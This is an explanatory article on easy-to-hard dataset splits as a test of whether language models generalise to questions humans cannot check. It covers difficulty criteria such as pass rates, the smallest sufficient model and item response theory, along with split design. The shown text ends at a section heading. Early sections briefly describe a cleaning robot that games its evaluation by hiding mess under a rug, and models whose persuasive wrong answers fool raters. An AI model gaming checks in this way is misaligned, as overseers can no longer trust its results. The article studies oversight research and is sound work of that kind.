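# Easy-to-hard dataset splits as a test of generalisation to questions humans cannot check

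## Why researchers divide datasets whose answers are known

An easy-to-hard split divides a dataset to test how well a language model handles questions harder than the ones it learned from, an ability called easy-to-hard generalisation. Researchers take questions with known answers, put some in an easy set and others in a hard set, train or prompt the model with only the easy questions and their answers, and score it on the hard ones. This imitates a future in which people can still supply correct answers to easy questions but can no longer check an AI system's answers to hard ones.

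Developers shape today's models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training then makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that this works well when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. They also describe a case where raters could not, in which an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code. A rater could still approve it, but the approval would carry little information about whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

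Researchers usually call this difficulty the scalable oversight problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced the term, and there the problem was mainly that careful evaluation takes too much time. In its example, a robot cleans an office. A user could judge the work best by inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so developers rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. A robot can then score well by hiding the mess under the rug.

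Later work focused more on whether people can judge a model's answers than on how much their judgments cost. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably, through labels, reward signals or critiques, in a way that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes mistakes that come from too little time, attention or care as tractable, but classes as fundamental the poor feedback that people give on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that even specialists often find it difficult to verify an AI-generated solution in their own field.

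### Nothing to score against

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Let f be the function that gives the right answer f(x) to every question x, and suppose that f is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. Training a model to compute f is then difficult, and so is checking that a trained model computes it.

One response to the training problem is to train the model only on questions for which people know f(x), and hope that it also gets the others right. Researchers still cannot check whether it does, because measuring its accuracy on those hard questions requires comparing its answers with f(x), which nobody knows. Human ratings cannot replace f(x), because they would measure whether the raters agree with the model. Raters would accept a wrong answer that persuaded them and might reject a right answer that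 they could not follow.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same point about research done by AI agents. It separates the true task, which developers want done, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to supervise. In the paper, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model behaves honestly, and the proxy is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests. Training on the proxy might well improve performance on the true task, but nobody can measure the improvement directly without some way of evaluating the true task.

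Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the outcome without measuring it, and the other is a better way to evaluate the true task. Neither is available, so for most of their proposed experiments they want stand-in tasks with known answers. These could be tasks that a specialist can judge but a layperson cannot, or completed research problems that are more recent than the model's training data.

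A question-answering dataset with an answer key is a similar but cheaper stand-in, though its questions are usually much more clear-cut than the research judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Some datasets, such as GPQA, exist partly for this purpose. GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written so that their answers are hard to find with a web search. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes GPQA's creators' hope that this difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

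### Hiding the answers to the hard part

MATH is a collection of 12,500 competition mathematics problems, each with a difficulty level from 1 to 5. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained on the easy problems with their solutions and answers, but used only the questions from the hard ones. MATH includes answers to the hard problems too, but the researchers withheld them until training was over. They then used these answers to mark the model's work on problems reserved for testing.

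Researchers have compared the hard problems in this setup to the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that were unsolved when the prizes were announced. They withhold the answer to a level 5 problem during training, so that it stands in for an open problem, and then use the known answer for scoring.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, state the rules more strictly. The researcher has a model, labelled examples of a significantly easier task, and unlabelled examples of the hard task. Training may not use any information about the true labels of the hard examples, not even the proportion of true to false. They score the results with the true labels of a separate test set, and they note that this information would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability. Hase, Bansal and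 colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, instead train the model on the easy set and use hard questions only in the test.

The MATH dataset comes with difficulty levels. When a dataset has none, researchers often split it using a small model, putting the questions it answers correctly in the easy set and the rest in the hard set. The small model then represents a human supervisor who is reliable only up to some level of difficulty. The strong model, the more capable one being tested, represents an AI system that knows more than its supervisors, and the hard set represents the questions people cannot check. The answer key for the hard set has no counterpart in that future situation and is there only for the experimenter. Hase and colleagues give this reason for basing one of their difficulty measures on a weaker model's errors, saying that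 it simulates a setting where people cannot label the hard problems they would like a strong model to solve. The simulation is only partly realistic, because someone has already answered every question in the hard set.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposed an earlier, related design in which a learning agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, such as a random 10%, but is evaluated on all of them. When the fraction is random, the attempts without a visible reward look much like those with one. The learner can't rely on that similarity in an easy-to-hard split, because the unlabelled questions differ systematically from the labelled ones.

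### Training on the easy set and scoring on the hard set

Most of these experiments start from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Often it has had no further training in following instructions or answering questions well. Burns and colleagues argue that a strong pretrained model should already have good internal representations of many tasks that people care about. Their intuition is that a model able to generate complicated code should also have some grasp of whether code follows the user's instructions. On this view, the supervisor only has to draw out a skill the model already has, so easy examples may be enough to show it what the researchers want. If the hard questions require a skill the model lacks, more easy answers will probably not supply it.

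Researchers can give a model the easy examples through fine-tuning or in-context learning. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the examples and changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. In in-context learning, the weights stay the same, and the researcher puts a few solved examples in the prompt (the text the model receives as input) before the new question. Hase and colleagues used eight or ten examples, depending on the dataset. Researchers also use zero-shot prompting, which includes no solved examples, to see what the model can do without any easy training. Some papers use "finetuning" loosely. Hase and colleagues also use it for in-context learning, which can confuse readers who expect the weights to change.

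As a network processes a question and a candidate answer, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe takes one of these lists, z, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the products to get a single score, w·z. Researchers train the probe by finding weights w that give correct answers in the easy set higher scores than incorrect ones, without changing the model itself. On a multiple-choice question, they score each option and take the highest-scoring one as the prediction.

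Accuracy is the natural measure for multiple-choice questions. Other experiments present one statement at a time and score how likely it is to be true. Canavan and colleagues, for example, end a prompt with a yes-or-no question and take the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. Turning such scores into verdicts requires choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives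 1.

Whatever the measure, researchers compute it on a held-out test set, whose questions they keep out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers. The answers can still influence the results through the researchers, who may try many methods, look at the test scores and keep what works. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they compared results with the true labels many times while developing their methods, and as a safeguard they set aside their largest model and about half of their language tasks throughout the project. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer of the network to probe based on how well one method performed on an unmodified version of a test dataset. Using known answers to make such choices is normal in machine learning, but it would be impossible with questions that nobody can check.

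### Two neighbouring designs

Researchers have other ways of imitating a supervisor who knows less than the model, and the literature often discusses them together with easy-to-hard splits. One is sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed from a 2021 proposal. It uses a model that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. In Bowman and colleagues' example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. They may question it, prompt it in different ways or train it further, but they may not ask a clinician or open a medical text. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

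Sandwiching and easy-to-hard splits both withhold the correct answers to the hard questions until scoring. Bowman and colleagues allow a simplified version of sandwiching in which an answer key replaces the experts. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts work on the hard questions themselves, using whatever help they can get from the model, and the experiment tests their technique. In an easy-to-hard split, nobody supervises the hard questions, so the result depends on what the model carries over from the easy ones.

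Weak-to-strong training, the main subject of Burns and colleagues' paper, does supervise the hard questions, but with labels that contain errors. In their experiment on chess puzzles, each of which has a known best move, they trained a small model on 50,000 puzzles with the correct moves. They then recorded its preferred moves on another 50,000 and trained a strong model on those moves, mistakes included. The same paper contains an easy-to-hard split of chess puzzles, based on Elo ratings, which are difficulty scores that come from people's attempts to solve the puzzles on a chess website. The researchers trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff such as 1,200, always with the correct move, and tested them on puzzles rated above 2,000. The training labels therefore include a small model's errors in weak-to-strong training but not in an easy-to-hard split, where a small model, if one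 is used, only sorts the questions.

Burns and colleagues describe the easy-to-hard setup as a classic covariate shift. The distribution of questions, P(x), differs between the easy training set and the hard test set, but the relation between a question and its correct answer, P(y | x), stays the same. Their weak-to-strong setup is closer to the reverse, which statisticians call concept shift. The training and test questions come from the same pool, but the training labels contain both random and systematic errors.

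When a strong model does poorly after weak-to-strong training, it may have copied the small model's mistakes or failed to extend what it learned, and the two are hard to tell apart. An easy-to-hard split rules out the first explanation as long as the answer key is right. However, this approach assumes that somebody can identify beforehand which questions people label correctly. Burns and colleagues thought it unclear which setup would be more relevant to supervising superhuman models.

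## How a small model's answers become difficulty labels

When a dataset has no difficulty levels, a researcher who wants an easy-to-hard split has to create them. A model-based difficulty criterion assigns levels using the questions, the answer key and a record of how one or more models answered. The simplest criteria keep only a yes or no for each question, while the most elaborate combine the answers of several thousand models.

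### One model, right or wrong

In the simplest version, the researcher runs the small model once on every question, then labels the questions it answers correctly as easy and the rest as hard. The model's accuracy therefore determines the sizes of the two sets, which may not suit the experiment. If the model gets 60% of the questions right, 60% of the dataset is labelled easy.

Researchers sorted questions this way before today's language models existed. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a dataset of 7,787 science questions from school tests, nearly all multiple-choice with four options. The researchers used two simple algorithms to divide the questions into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set.

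The first algorithm paired the question with each answer option, searched about 50 billion tokens of web text for a matching sentence (a token is a word or part of a word), and picked the option with the best match. The second measured how strongly phrases in the question were associated with phrases in each option, and picked the option with the highest average. It scored the association between two phrases x and y as log[p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))], where p(x, y) is the probability that both occur within a ten-word window. A question entered the Challenge Set only if both algorithms got it wrong. That put 2,590 questions in the Challenge Set and 5,197 in the Easy Set.

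Both algorithms correctly answered a question about which property of air a barometer measures, because barometers and pressure appear together on many web pages. They both failed on a question about which property of a mineral people can determine just by looking at it. The answer is lustre, but few pages include this fact, and "mineral" often occurs near "hardness", one of the wrong options.

Clark and colleagues wanted to stop simple algorithms from dominating the scores on their dataset, and had no human supervisor in mind. They acknowledged that their rule only approximates what people mean by a hard question. One of their results shows how much the labels depended on the algorithms' details. When they gave the search algorithm a different collection of text, its score on the Challenge Set rose from near zero to about the level of random guessing, which is roughly a quarter of the questions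 when each has four options. The questions it now answered correctly would have been in the Easy Set if the researchers had started with that collection.

A right-or-wrong label depends on the format of the question as well as on the model. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) finds that ARC's Challenge Set looks much harder than its Easy Set for modern language models mainly because many evaluations score each answer option separately, without showing the model the alternatives. When the model sees all the options together, the accuracy gap between the two sets becomes up to six times smaller.

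### Pass rates

Language models usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute, so a model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Researchers can therefore sample n answers to each question and count the number c that are correct. The pass rate c/n measures difficulty, with a lower rate meaning a harder question.

The cut-offs are often extreme. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) samples eight answers to each question and labels it easy if all eight are correct, hard if none is, and medium otherwise. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, apply the same rule to only four answers.

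A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers can estimate it from a larger sample of n answers as

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k),

where "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. If one answer out of eight is correct, pass@4 is 1 − 35/70, or 0.5, because half of all possible groups of four include the correct one.

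With few samples, the hard label is unreliable. If a model answers a question correctly one time in ten, the chance that four samples all fail is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With eight samples it is 43%, and with 64 it is about 0.1%. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) therefore calls a problem hard only if all 64 samples are wrong, and *POPE* (2026) uses up to 128. *POPE* also warns that a tight limit on answer length makes easy problems look hard, because the model runs out of room. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) takes 2,048 samples per question, which is enough to sort questions into five equal groups by pass rate. Researchers who can't draw that many samples sometimes smooth the estimates instead. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that pass rates from 8 or 16 samples fluctuate considerably even when the model stays the same, and averages them over successive rounds of training.

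In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined questions labelled hard because all six of a model's sampled answers were wrong. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (the weights inside a model, whose number is the usual measure of its size). All six samples failed on 5 to 8% of questions from GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics word problems, and on 29 to 44% of problems from MATH. The researchers then gave each model six more attempts using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. In five of these attempts, they also artificially changed the model's activations. Together, the six greedy attempts solved 10 to 23% of the mathematics questions that sampling had missed.

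Zhou and colleagues conclude that sampling mislabels a good part of the questions it places in the hardest group. Their evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a model with altered activations is not quite the same model, and six more samples from the unaltered model would also have solved some questions with low pass rates. Greedy decoding alone recovered at most 6%. Still, some of their cases involve no alteration. One MATH problem asks how many ways there are to arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table if the two green ones may not touch. A 3-billion-parameter model got this wrong in all six samples but reached the correct answer, 588, with greedy decoding. The question would therefore be labelled easy if the criterion used one greedy answer, but hard if it used six samples.

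Most of these papers are about reinforcement learning, in which researchers reward a model for sampled answers that match the key. A question the model never gets right earns no reward, so the model learns little from it. It therefore makes sense to measure pass rates on the model about to be trained. In an easy-to-hard split, measuring them on the strong model would fill the hard set with questions that model fails, many of which require skills it lacks, so the pass rates have to come from the small model instead. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) comes close to this. It removes a problem as too easy if a separate model, comparable to the one in training or slightly weaker, solves it in more than a chosen fraction of attempts.

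### The smallest sufficient model

Burns and colleagues had no difficulty ratings for their language tasks, so they created them from a series of models of increasing size. They trained each model on correct labels and recorded its predictions on questions held out of its training. A question's difficulty is the compute (the amount of computation that went into pretraining) of the smallest model that answers correctly and above which every larger model also answers correctly. If models W₁, W₂, … have compute C₁ < C₂ < …, this is

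difficulty(x) = the smallest Cᵢ such that Wᵢ, Wᵢ₊₁, … and the largest model all answer x correctly.

Burns and colleagues illustrate the rule with a question that models W₁, W₃ and W₄ answer correctly and W₂ gets wrong. The question's difficulty is C₃, although W₁, the smallest model, got it right. W₁'s success doesn't count because W₂ has more compute and failed, which suggests that W₁ may have been lucky. Lucky guesses were common in these experiments because the researchers had converted every task to a choice between two answers.

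If the researchers had not held the questions out, a question could look easy just because a small model had memorised its answer. The rule gives no finite difficulty to a question that the largest model gets wrong. Burns and colleagues include such questions in the training set only at the cut-off marked ∞ in their results, where they train on everything.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single model that reasons in writing before it answers. It defines a problem's difficulty as the length of the shortest opening part of this reasoning that is enough for the model to answer correctly. If further reasoning leads the model to a wrong answer, the difficulty stays the same. A rule like this, based only on the first success, would give the question in the four-model example a difficulty of C₁.

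### Confidence in the correct answer

A model counts as right whether it gives the correct option a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Researchers can keep this difference by recording the probability.

Hase and colleagues do this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, namely Falcon-7b, Mistral-7b, Persimmon-8b and Llama-1-7b. They train each one separately on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples, and after each run record the probability it gives to the correct answer of every test question. The score of a question x with correct answer y is the average over the 20 runs,

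score(x) = (1/20) Σ p(y | x),

and a high score means an easy question. A question that the models get right after only five examples scores higher than one that takes 900. To measure difficulty for in-context learning, the researchers skip the training and use the probabilities the models give without any examples. In each case they cut the scores at the 30th and 70th percentiles, which gives an easy set and a hard set of equal size and leaves the middle 40% out of both.

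Hase and colleagues call the measure minimum description length, a term from information theory for how briefly someone could write down the correct answers using a model's predictions. They left it out for GSM8K when they compared their difficulty measures, because they consider it valid only if the models predict the data reasonably well. The 7-billion-parameter models had extremely high loss on the GSM8K questions, meaning they gave the correct answers very low probabilities. Splitting the questions at percentiles would have hidden this failure, because 30% of them land in the easy set even if the models can't answer any.

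Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, measure difficulty in a similar way but without training any models to do so. For three of their twelve datasets, which contain science questions, product reviews and pairs of sentences, they use Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They put five solved examples in the prompt and compute each model's cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x), which rises as the model gives the correct answer less probability. A question's difficulty is its average loss over these models. The easiest quarter of each dataset becomes the easy set and the hardest quarter the hard set. They intend the average as a rough measure of how much computation a question requires, which is close to what Burns and colleagues measure with their series of models.

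Averaging probabilities and averaging losses can rank questions differently by difficulty. Suppose two models each give the correct answer to one question a probability of 0.5, but give the correct answer to another question probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05. The second question is slightly easier by average probability (0.52 against 0.50) but much harder by average loss (1.50 against 0.69, using natural logarithms), because the loss heavily penalises giving the correct answer a very low probability.

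### Six questions under three criteria

Researchers can also average correctness over models of different sizes. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) measures a problem's difficulty by accuracy on it across all the models in the study and all their sampled answers. The table below uses invented data to compare this average with two of the earlier criteria. Four models, from the smallest (M1) to the largest (M4), each answered six questions once. The single-model criterion uses M1.

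| Question | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M1 alone | Smallest sufficient model | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | easy | M1 | 4/4 |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | easy | M3 | 3/4 |
| C | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | hard | M2 | 3/4 |
| D | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | easy | M4 | 2/4 |
| E | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | hard | M3 | 2/4 |
| F | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | easy | none | 3/4 |

Question B repeats the pattern in Burns and colleagues' example. It is easier than C when judged by M1's answer alone, harder when judged by the smallest sufficient model, and equally hard when judged by the average. Three of the four models answer question F correctly, but it has no sufficient model because the largest one gets it wrong, perhaps through bad luck or an error in the answer key.

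Suppose the researcher can use any of three criteria to call a question easy: M1 is sufficient, M2 is sufficient, or the average is at least 3/4. A is easy and E is hard under all three, but the labels of the other four questions depend on the criterion. Replacing M1 with M2 reverses the labels of B, C and D.

### Item response theory

B, C and F have the same average although a different model failed on each. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) objects to average failure rates for this reason, arguing that a question's difficulty should also depend on the ability of the models that fail or solve it. It recommends item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

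Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, apply IRT to the answers of thousands of language models. They use its one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, in which the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(rᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. (The paper prints βⱼ, evidently by mistake, since the difficulty belongs to the question.) A model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the difficulty, 88% when its ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. The researchers have only the table of right and wrong answers, so they look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit it.

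Kordi and colleagues took the answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that recorded models' test results. Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered the questions, depending on the dataset. The researchers estimated difficulties separately for six datasets, then sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty and divided them into ten bins of equal size. A bin holds about 1,200 questions in the largest dataset, MMLU-Pro, and about 76 in the smallest, MuSR.

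They prefer IRT to average accuracy because it accounts for the models' abilities as well as the questions' difficulty. In the one-parameter version, though, this makes little difference to the order of the questions if every model has answered every one. The standard fitting method sets βᵢ so that the predicted number of correct answers to question i, summed over all models, equals the actual number. With complete data, βᵢ depends only on this total and not on which models were right, so B, C and F still tie and the questions fall in the same order as by average pass rate. Kordi and colleagues use a Bayesian fitting method that should leave this order almost unchanged. They included every model with results for a given dataset, so their tables were probably close to complete, and simple counting would have produced much the same ten bins.

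IRT is more useful when the table has gaps. If only weak models tried one question and only strong models tried another, and half of each group succeeded, the two questions have equal averages, but IRT gives the second a higher difficulty. IRT is also more useful in its two-parameter version, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses. This version gives each question a second number, its discrimination, which multiplies θⱼ − βᵢ and determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The fit depends on which models succeeded, so B and C would no longer have to tie. A question that strong models miss about as often as weak ones gets a low discrimination, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* finds that many such questions have wrong answers in the key.

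Elo chess ratings likewise turn the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. The chess website in Burns and colleagues' experiment rates puzzles this way, treating each attempt as a game between the puzzle and a person. The researchers extended this to other tasks by repeatedly asking GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and calculating Elo scores from its choices. GPT-4 never has to answer the questions, so these scores measure only how difficult it judges them to be. Longer questions tended to get higher scores, even though their extra context may make some of them easier for small models.

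### Cost, resolution and the choice of models

Collecting a single answer per question takes almost no compute, and pass rates multiply that amount by the number of samples. The method of Burns and colleagues requires training every model in the series, with some questions held out each time, and that of Hase and colleagues requires 20 training runs for each dataset. IRT seems to need the most compute. The GSM8K table alone would contain about 7.7 million answers if every model had answered every question. Kordi and colleagues avoided nearly all of this computation by downloading existing results, but this works only for datasets on the leaderboard, and usually only for their test questions. A researcher with a new dataset has to run the models, though perhaps not many of them. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* reports stable difficulty estimates from 12 models, but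 stresses that the models need to differ widely in ability.

The criteria also differ in how finely they separate questions. Marking one answer per question right or wrong gives two levels, and counting the correct answers among n samples gives n + 1. A series of four models gives five levels, including one for questions that none of the models can answer. Probabilities, losses and IRT estimates can rank thousands of questions, which let Kordi and colleagues make ten bins where others had two or three. A finer scale isn't necessarily accurate, as Hase and colleagues found with GSM8K.

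Combining many models makes the labels depend less on any one of them. This matters less if the same questions are hard for different models. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) compared models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on data about which of two responses people prefer. It found that examples that were easy for a smaller model, meaning the model had low loss on them, were usually easy for a larger one too. Some of this overlap was inevitable because most examples counted as easy, 63.7% of them for the 3-billion-parameter model and 81.3% for the largest. Even if the two models' losses had been unrelated, about 81% of the smaller model's easy examples would also have been easy for the larger one.

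In an easy-to-hard split, however, researchers want some dependence on a particular model, because the easy set should contain the questions that one supervisor could label correctly. A single model's right and wrong answers measure that limit directly but unreliably. A difficulty score based on thousands of models, weak and strong, is more stable but doesn't correspond to any one supervisor. To represent a particular supervisor, the researcher has to choose a level of ability, θ, and classify as easy the questions that a model of that ability would probably get right. Kordi and colleagues didn't need to do this because they wanted to compare training on every level of difficulty.

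### Why the labels age

Difficulty labels of this kind record how particular models performed, and new small models soon perform better. The four models that did badly on GSM8K in Hase and colleagues' study came out in 2023. Zhou and colleagues' tests included two models from 2024 with only 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 84% and 75% of their GSM8K questions correctly. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the newer models had been trained to follow instructions and could write out their reasoning, but a researcher choosing a small model today would choose one like these. If a question counted as hard only when all six samples failed, GSM8K would supply just 50 to 85 hard questions per thousand.

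Much of the difference in difficulty between ARC's Easy and Challenge Sets has also disappeared for modern models that see all the answer options, although the questions' labels haven't changed. In 2018, the neural networks that Clark and colleagues tested scored well on the Easy Set but did no better than random guessing on the Challenge Set, to within the margin of error.

A researcher can keep the labels made with an older small model or make new ones with a newer model. The old labels allow comparison with earlier experiments, but they represent a weaker supervisor than anyone would now choose, and the hard set includes many questions that a current supervisor could answer. New labels remove those questions, but the hard set becomes smaller, and results from 2023 and 2026 then concern different questions even if the dataset has the same name. Newer small models may also have seen the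 questions and answers of a well-known public dataset during pretraining, in which case their correct answers are weak evidence that the questions are easy.

The ranking of questions by difficulty seems to stay valid for longer than a fixed cutoff between easy and hard. Kordi and colleagues tested their ten difficulty bins on Qwen3 models, which they had not used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. Better models get more questions right at every level, so a fixed cutoff becomes outdated, but a researcher could raise it without estimating the difficulties again.

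Difficulty labels go out of date much faster when the model that supplies them is still being trained. *DARE* (2026) compared several ways of estimating difficulty while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model was trained with reinforcement learning. It checked each estimate against the model's current failure rate, and the errors grew as training progressed. For this reason, Li and colleagues distinguish a teacher model's pass rate, which they can measure once before training, from that of the student learning from it, which keeps changing. The small model in an easy-to-hard split resembles the teacher, because its weights stay fixed while the strong model trains.

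Pass rates are the most common difficulty criterion from 2025 and 2026, and researchers generally measure them anew for each model they use. Some safety researchers have recently avoided scoring questions altogether. Canavan and colleagues train their easy-to-hard probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, and test it on whether proposed solutions to GSM8K problems are correct. Comparing two numbers will remain easier than solving a word problem however much small models improve, so this split can't become outdated in the way that ARC's did. But its two halves are different tasks, so a probe that fails on the second may do so because of the change of task as much as the increase in difficulty.

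## How the training and test sets are built and scored

Once every question has a difficulty label, a researcher has to decide which count as easy and which as hard, how many to train on, which to test on, and what to compare the score with. Different choices can lead two teams to different conclusions even if they start from the same dataset and difficulty labels.

### Where to cut

A single cut through the middle of the dataset uses every question, but it leaves very similar questions on either side. Difficulty scores also contain errors, so some questions near the cut end up on the wrong side of it. Many researchers therefore leave out a band in the middle. Hase and colleagues leave out the middle 40%, but when a dataset has natural levels, they choose the limits by hand. In ARC, they treat questions for school grades 3 to 5 as easy and those for grade 8 as hard. In GSM8K, easy problems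 take two or three reasoning steps and hard ones take six to eleven. The science and mathematics questions they use from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, have only two levels, high school and college, so there is no middle to remove.

Leaving out questions of medium difficulty shrinks the dataset, and hard questions are often scarce to begin with. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. Only 427 of the 2,290 questions that Hase and colleagues use require four or five facts and count as hard. Without the middle, it is also impossible to see where performance starts to fall. Kordi and colleagues avoid this by keeping all ten of their difficulty bins, training on one bin at a time and testing on the other nine.

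The test is more demanding when the gap between easy and hard questions is wider. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, the upper limit for easy puzzles varies from an Elo rating of 1,300 down to 800, and hard puzzles are rated at least 2,000. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 1,300 has an even chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating but less than a 2% chance of solving one rated 2,000. For a player rated 800, the chance is about 0.1%. A supervisor at either level could contribute almost nothing on the hard puzzles. The gap between grade 5 and grade 8 science is much smaller.

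Hase and colleagues train on third-grade questions from ARC and test on college questions from MMLU to get a wider gap in difficulty than any one of their datasets offers. Both datasets contain multiple-choice science questions in the same prompt format, but their subjects and style differ, so any drop in performance could come partly from the change of dataset.

Splitting questions by difficulty can also split them by answer. One dataset from Mallen and colleagues asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, and counts larger cities as easier. The answer is always yes in the easy set, so a probe trained on it could not learn what distinguishes true statements from false ones, and the researchers had to leave the dataset out of their easy-to-hard results. Hase and colleagues had a similar problem with answer length as a difficulty criterion, which would have put every "no" in StrategyQA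 in one set and every "yes" in the other.

Researchers can check for this by counting how often each answer appears on each side of the cut. In their language tasks, Burns and colleagues also balance the labels. If more than 55% of a dataset's examples have the same label, they drop some of those examples at random until the two labels are equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. Canavan and colleagues object that many real datasets are unbalanced, and that balanced training sets can make a method look better than it would be in use.

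### Equal numbers and correct labels

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 questions, of which 2,000 are at the lowest difficulty level. A model trained on all 10,000 will probably beat one trained on the easiest 2,000, but this could be entirely because it had 8,000 more examples, not because those examples were harder.

Burns and colleagues designed their experiment on language tasks to rule this out. They train on questions up to a difficulty cut-off, then repeat this with higher cut-offs. Each time, they randomly sample as many questions as the lowest difficulty level contains, which would be 2,000 in the example above. They take every training label from the answer key, so raising the cut-off does not bring in more wrong labels, as it would if a person or a small model supplied them. They score every model on the same held-out test set. Only the difficulty of the training questions varies between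 runs, so a difference in accuracy larger than chance variation should be due to difficulty.

The training sets overlap in difficulty because each includes all the questions below its cut-off. In the example, a sample of 2,000 from the full dataset would contain about 400 questions from the lowest level. The contrast between training sets is therefore weaker than if one were purely easy and the other purely hard. The control on labels also depends on the answer key being equally accurate at every level.

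Comparing easy training with hard training requires hard questions for both training and testing, so the number available limits the size of both sets. Hase and colleagues had 603 college questions from MMLU. They used 160 training examples, both for fine-tuning and for linear probes, which left 443 hard questions for testing in each run. With 443 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is almost five percentage points either way, and a larger training set would have widened it. They repeated each experiment five times with a different random choice of training examples, so most of the hard questions were tested in several runs.

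Burns and colleagues trained on 50,000 chess puzzles at every cut-off except 800, where only about 25,000 were available, so any weakness at that cut-off could come from having half as much data. Kordi and colleagues divide each dataset into ten equal bins, but the bins can be too small. Two further datasets had fewer than 550 questions each, and models trained on their bins of fewer than 55 questions showed no real sign of learning the task, so the researchers left these datasets out of their main results. A lack of improvement on harder questions would have meant little there, since the models had learned hardly anything that could carry over.

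Training and test sets must also not share material. Burns and colleagues turn each multiple-choice question into several statements by pairing it with each candidate answer. When they divide a dataset in half to produce weak labels, they keep all the statements from one question in the same half. An easy-to-hard split needs the same precaution if it assigns difficulty to each statement separately. Otherwise the same question could appear in training with one candidate answer and in the test with another.

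Equal sizes and perfect labels isolate the effect of difficulty, but in practice hard questions cost more to label, and people make more mistakes on them. Hase and colleagues therefore also test what happens when a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, by comparing 40 easy examples with 20 hard ones. In other comparisons, hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones.

### Which questions the test contains

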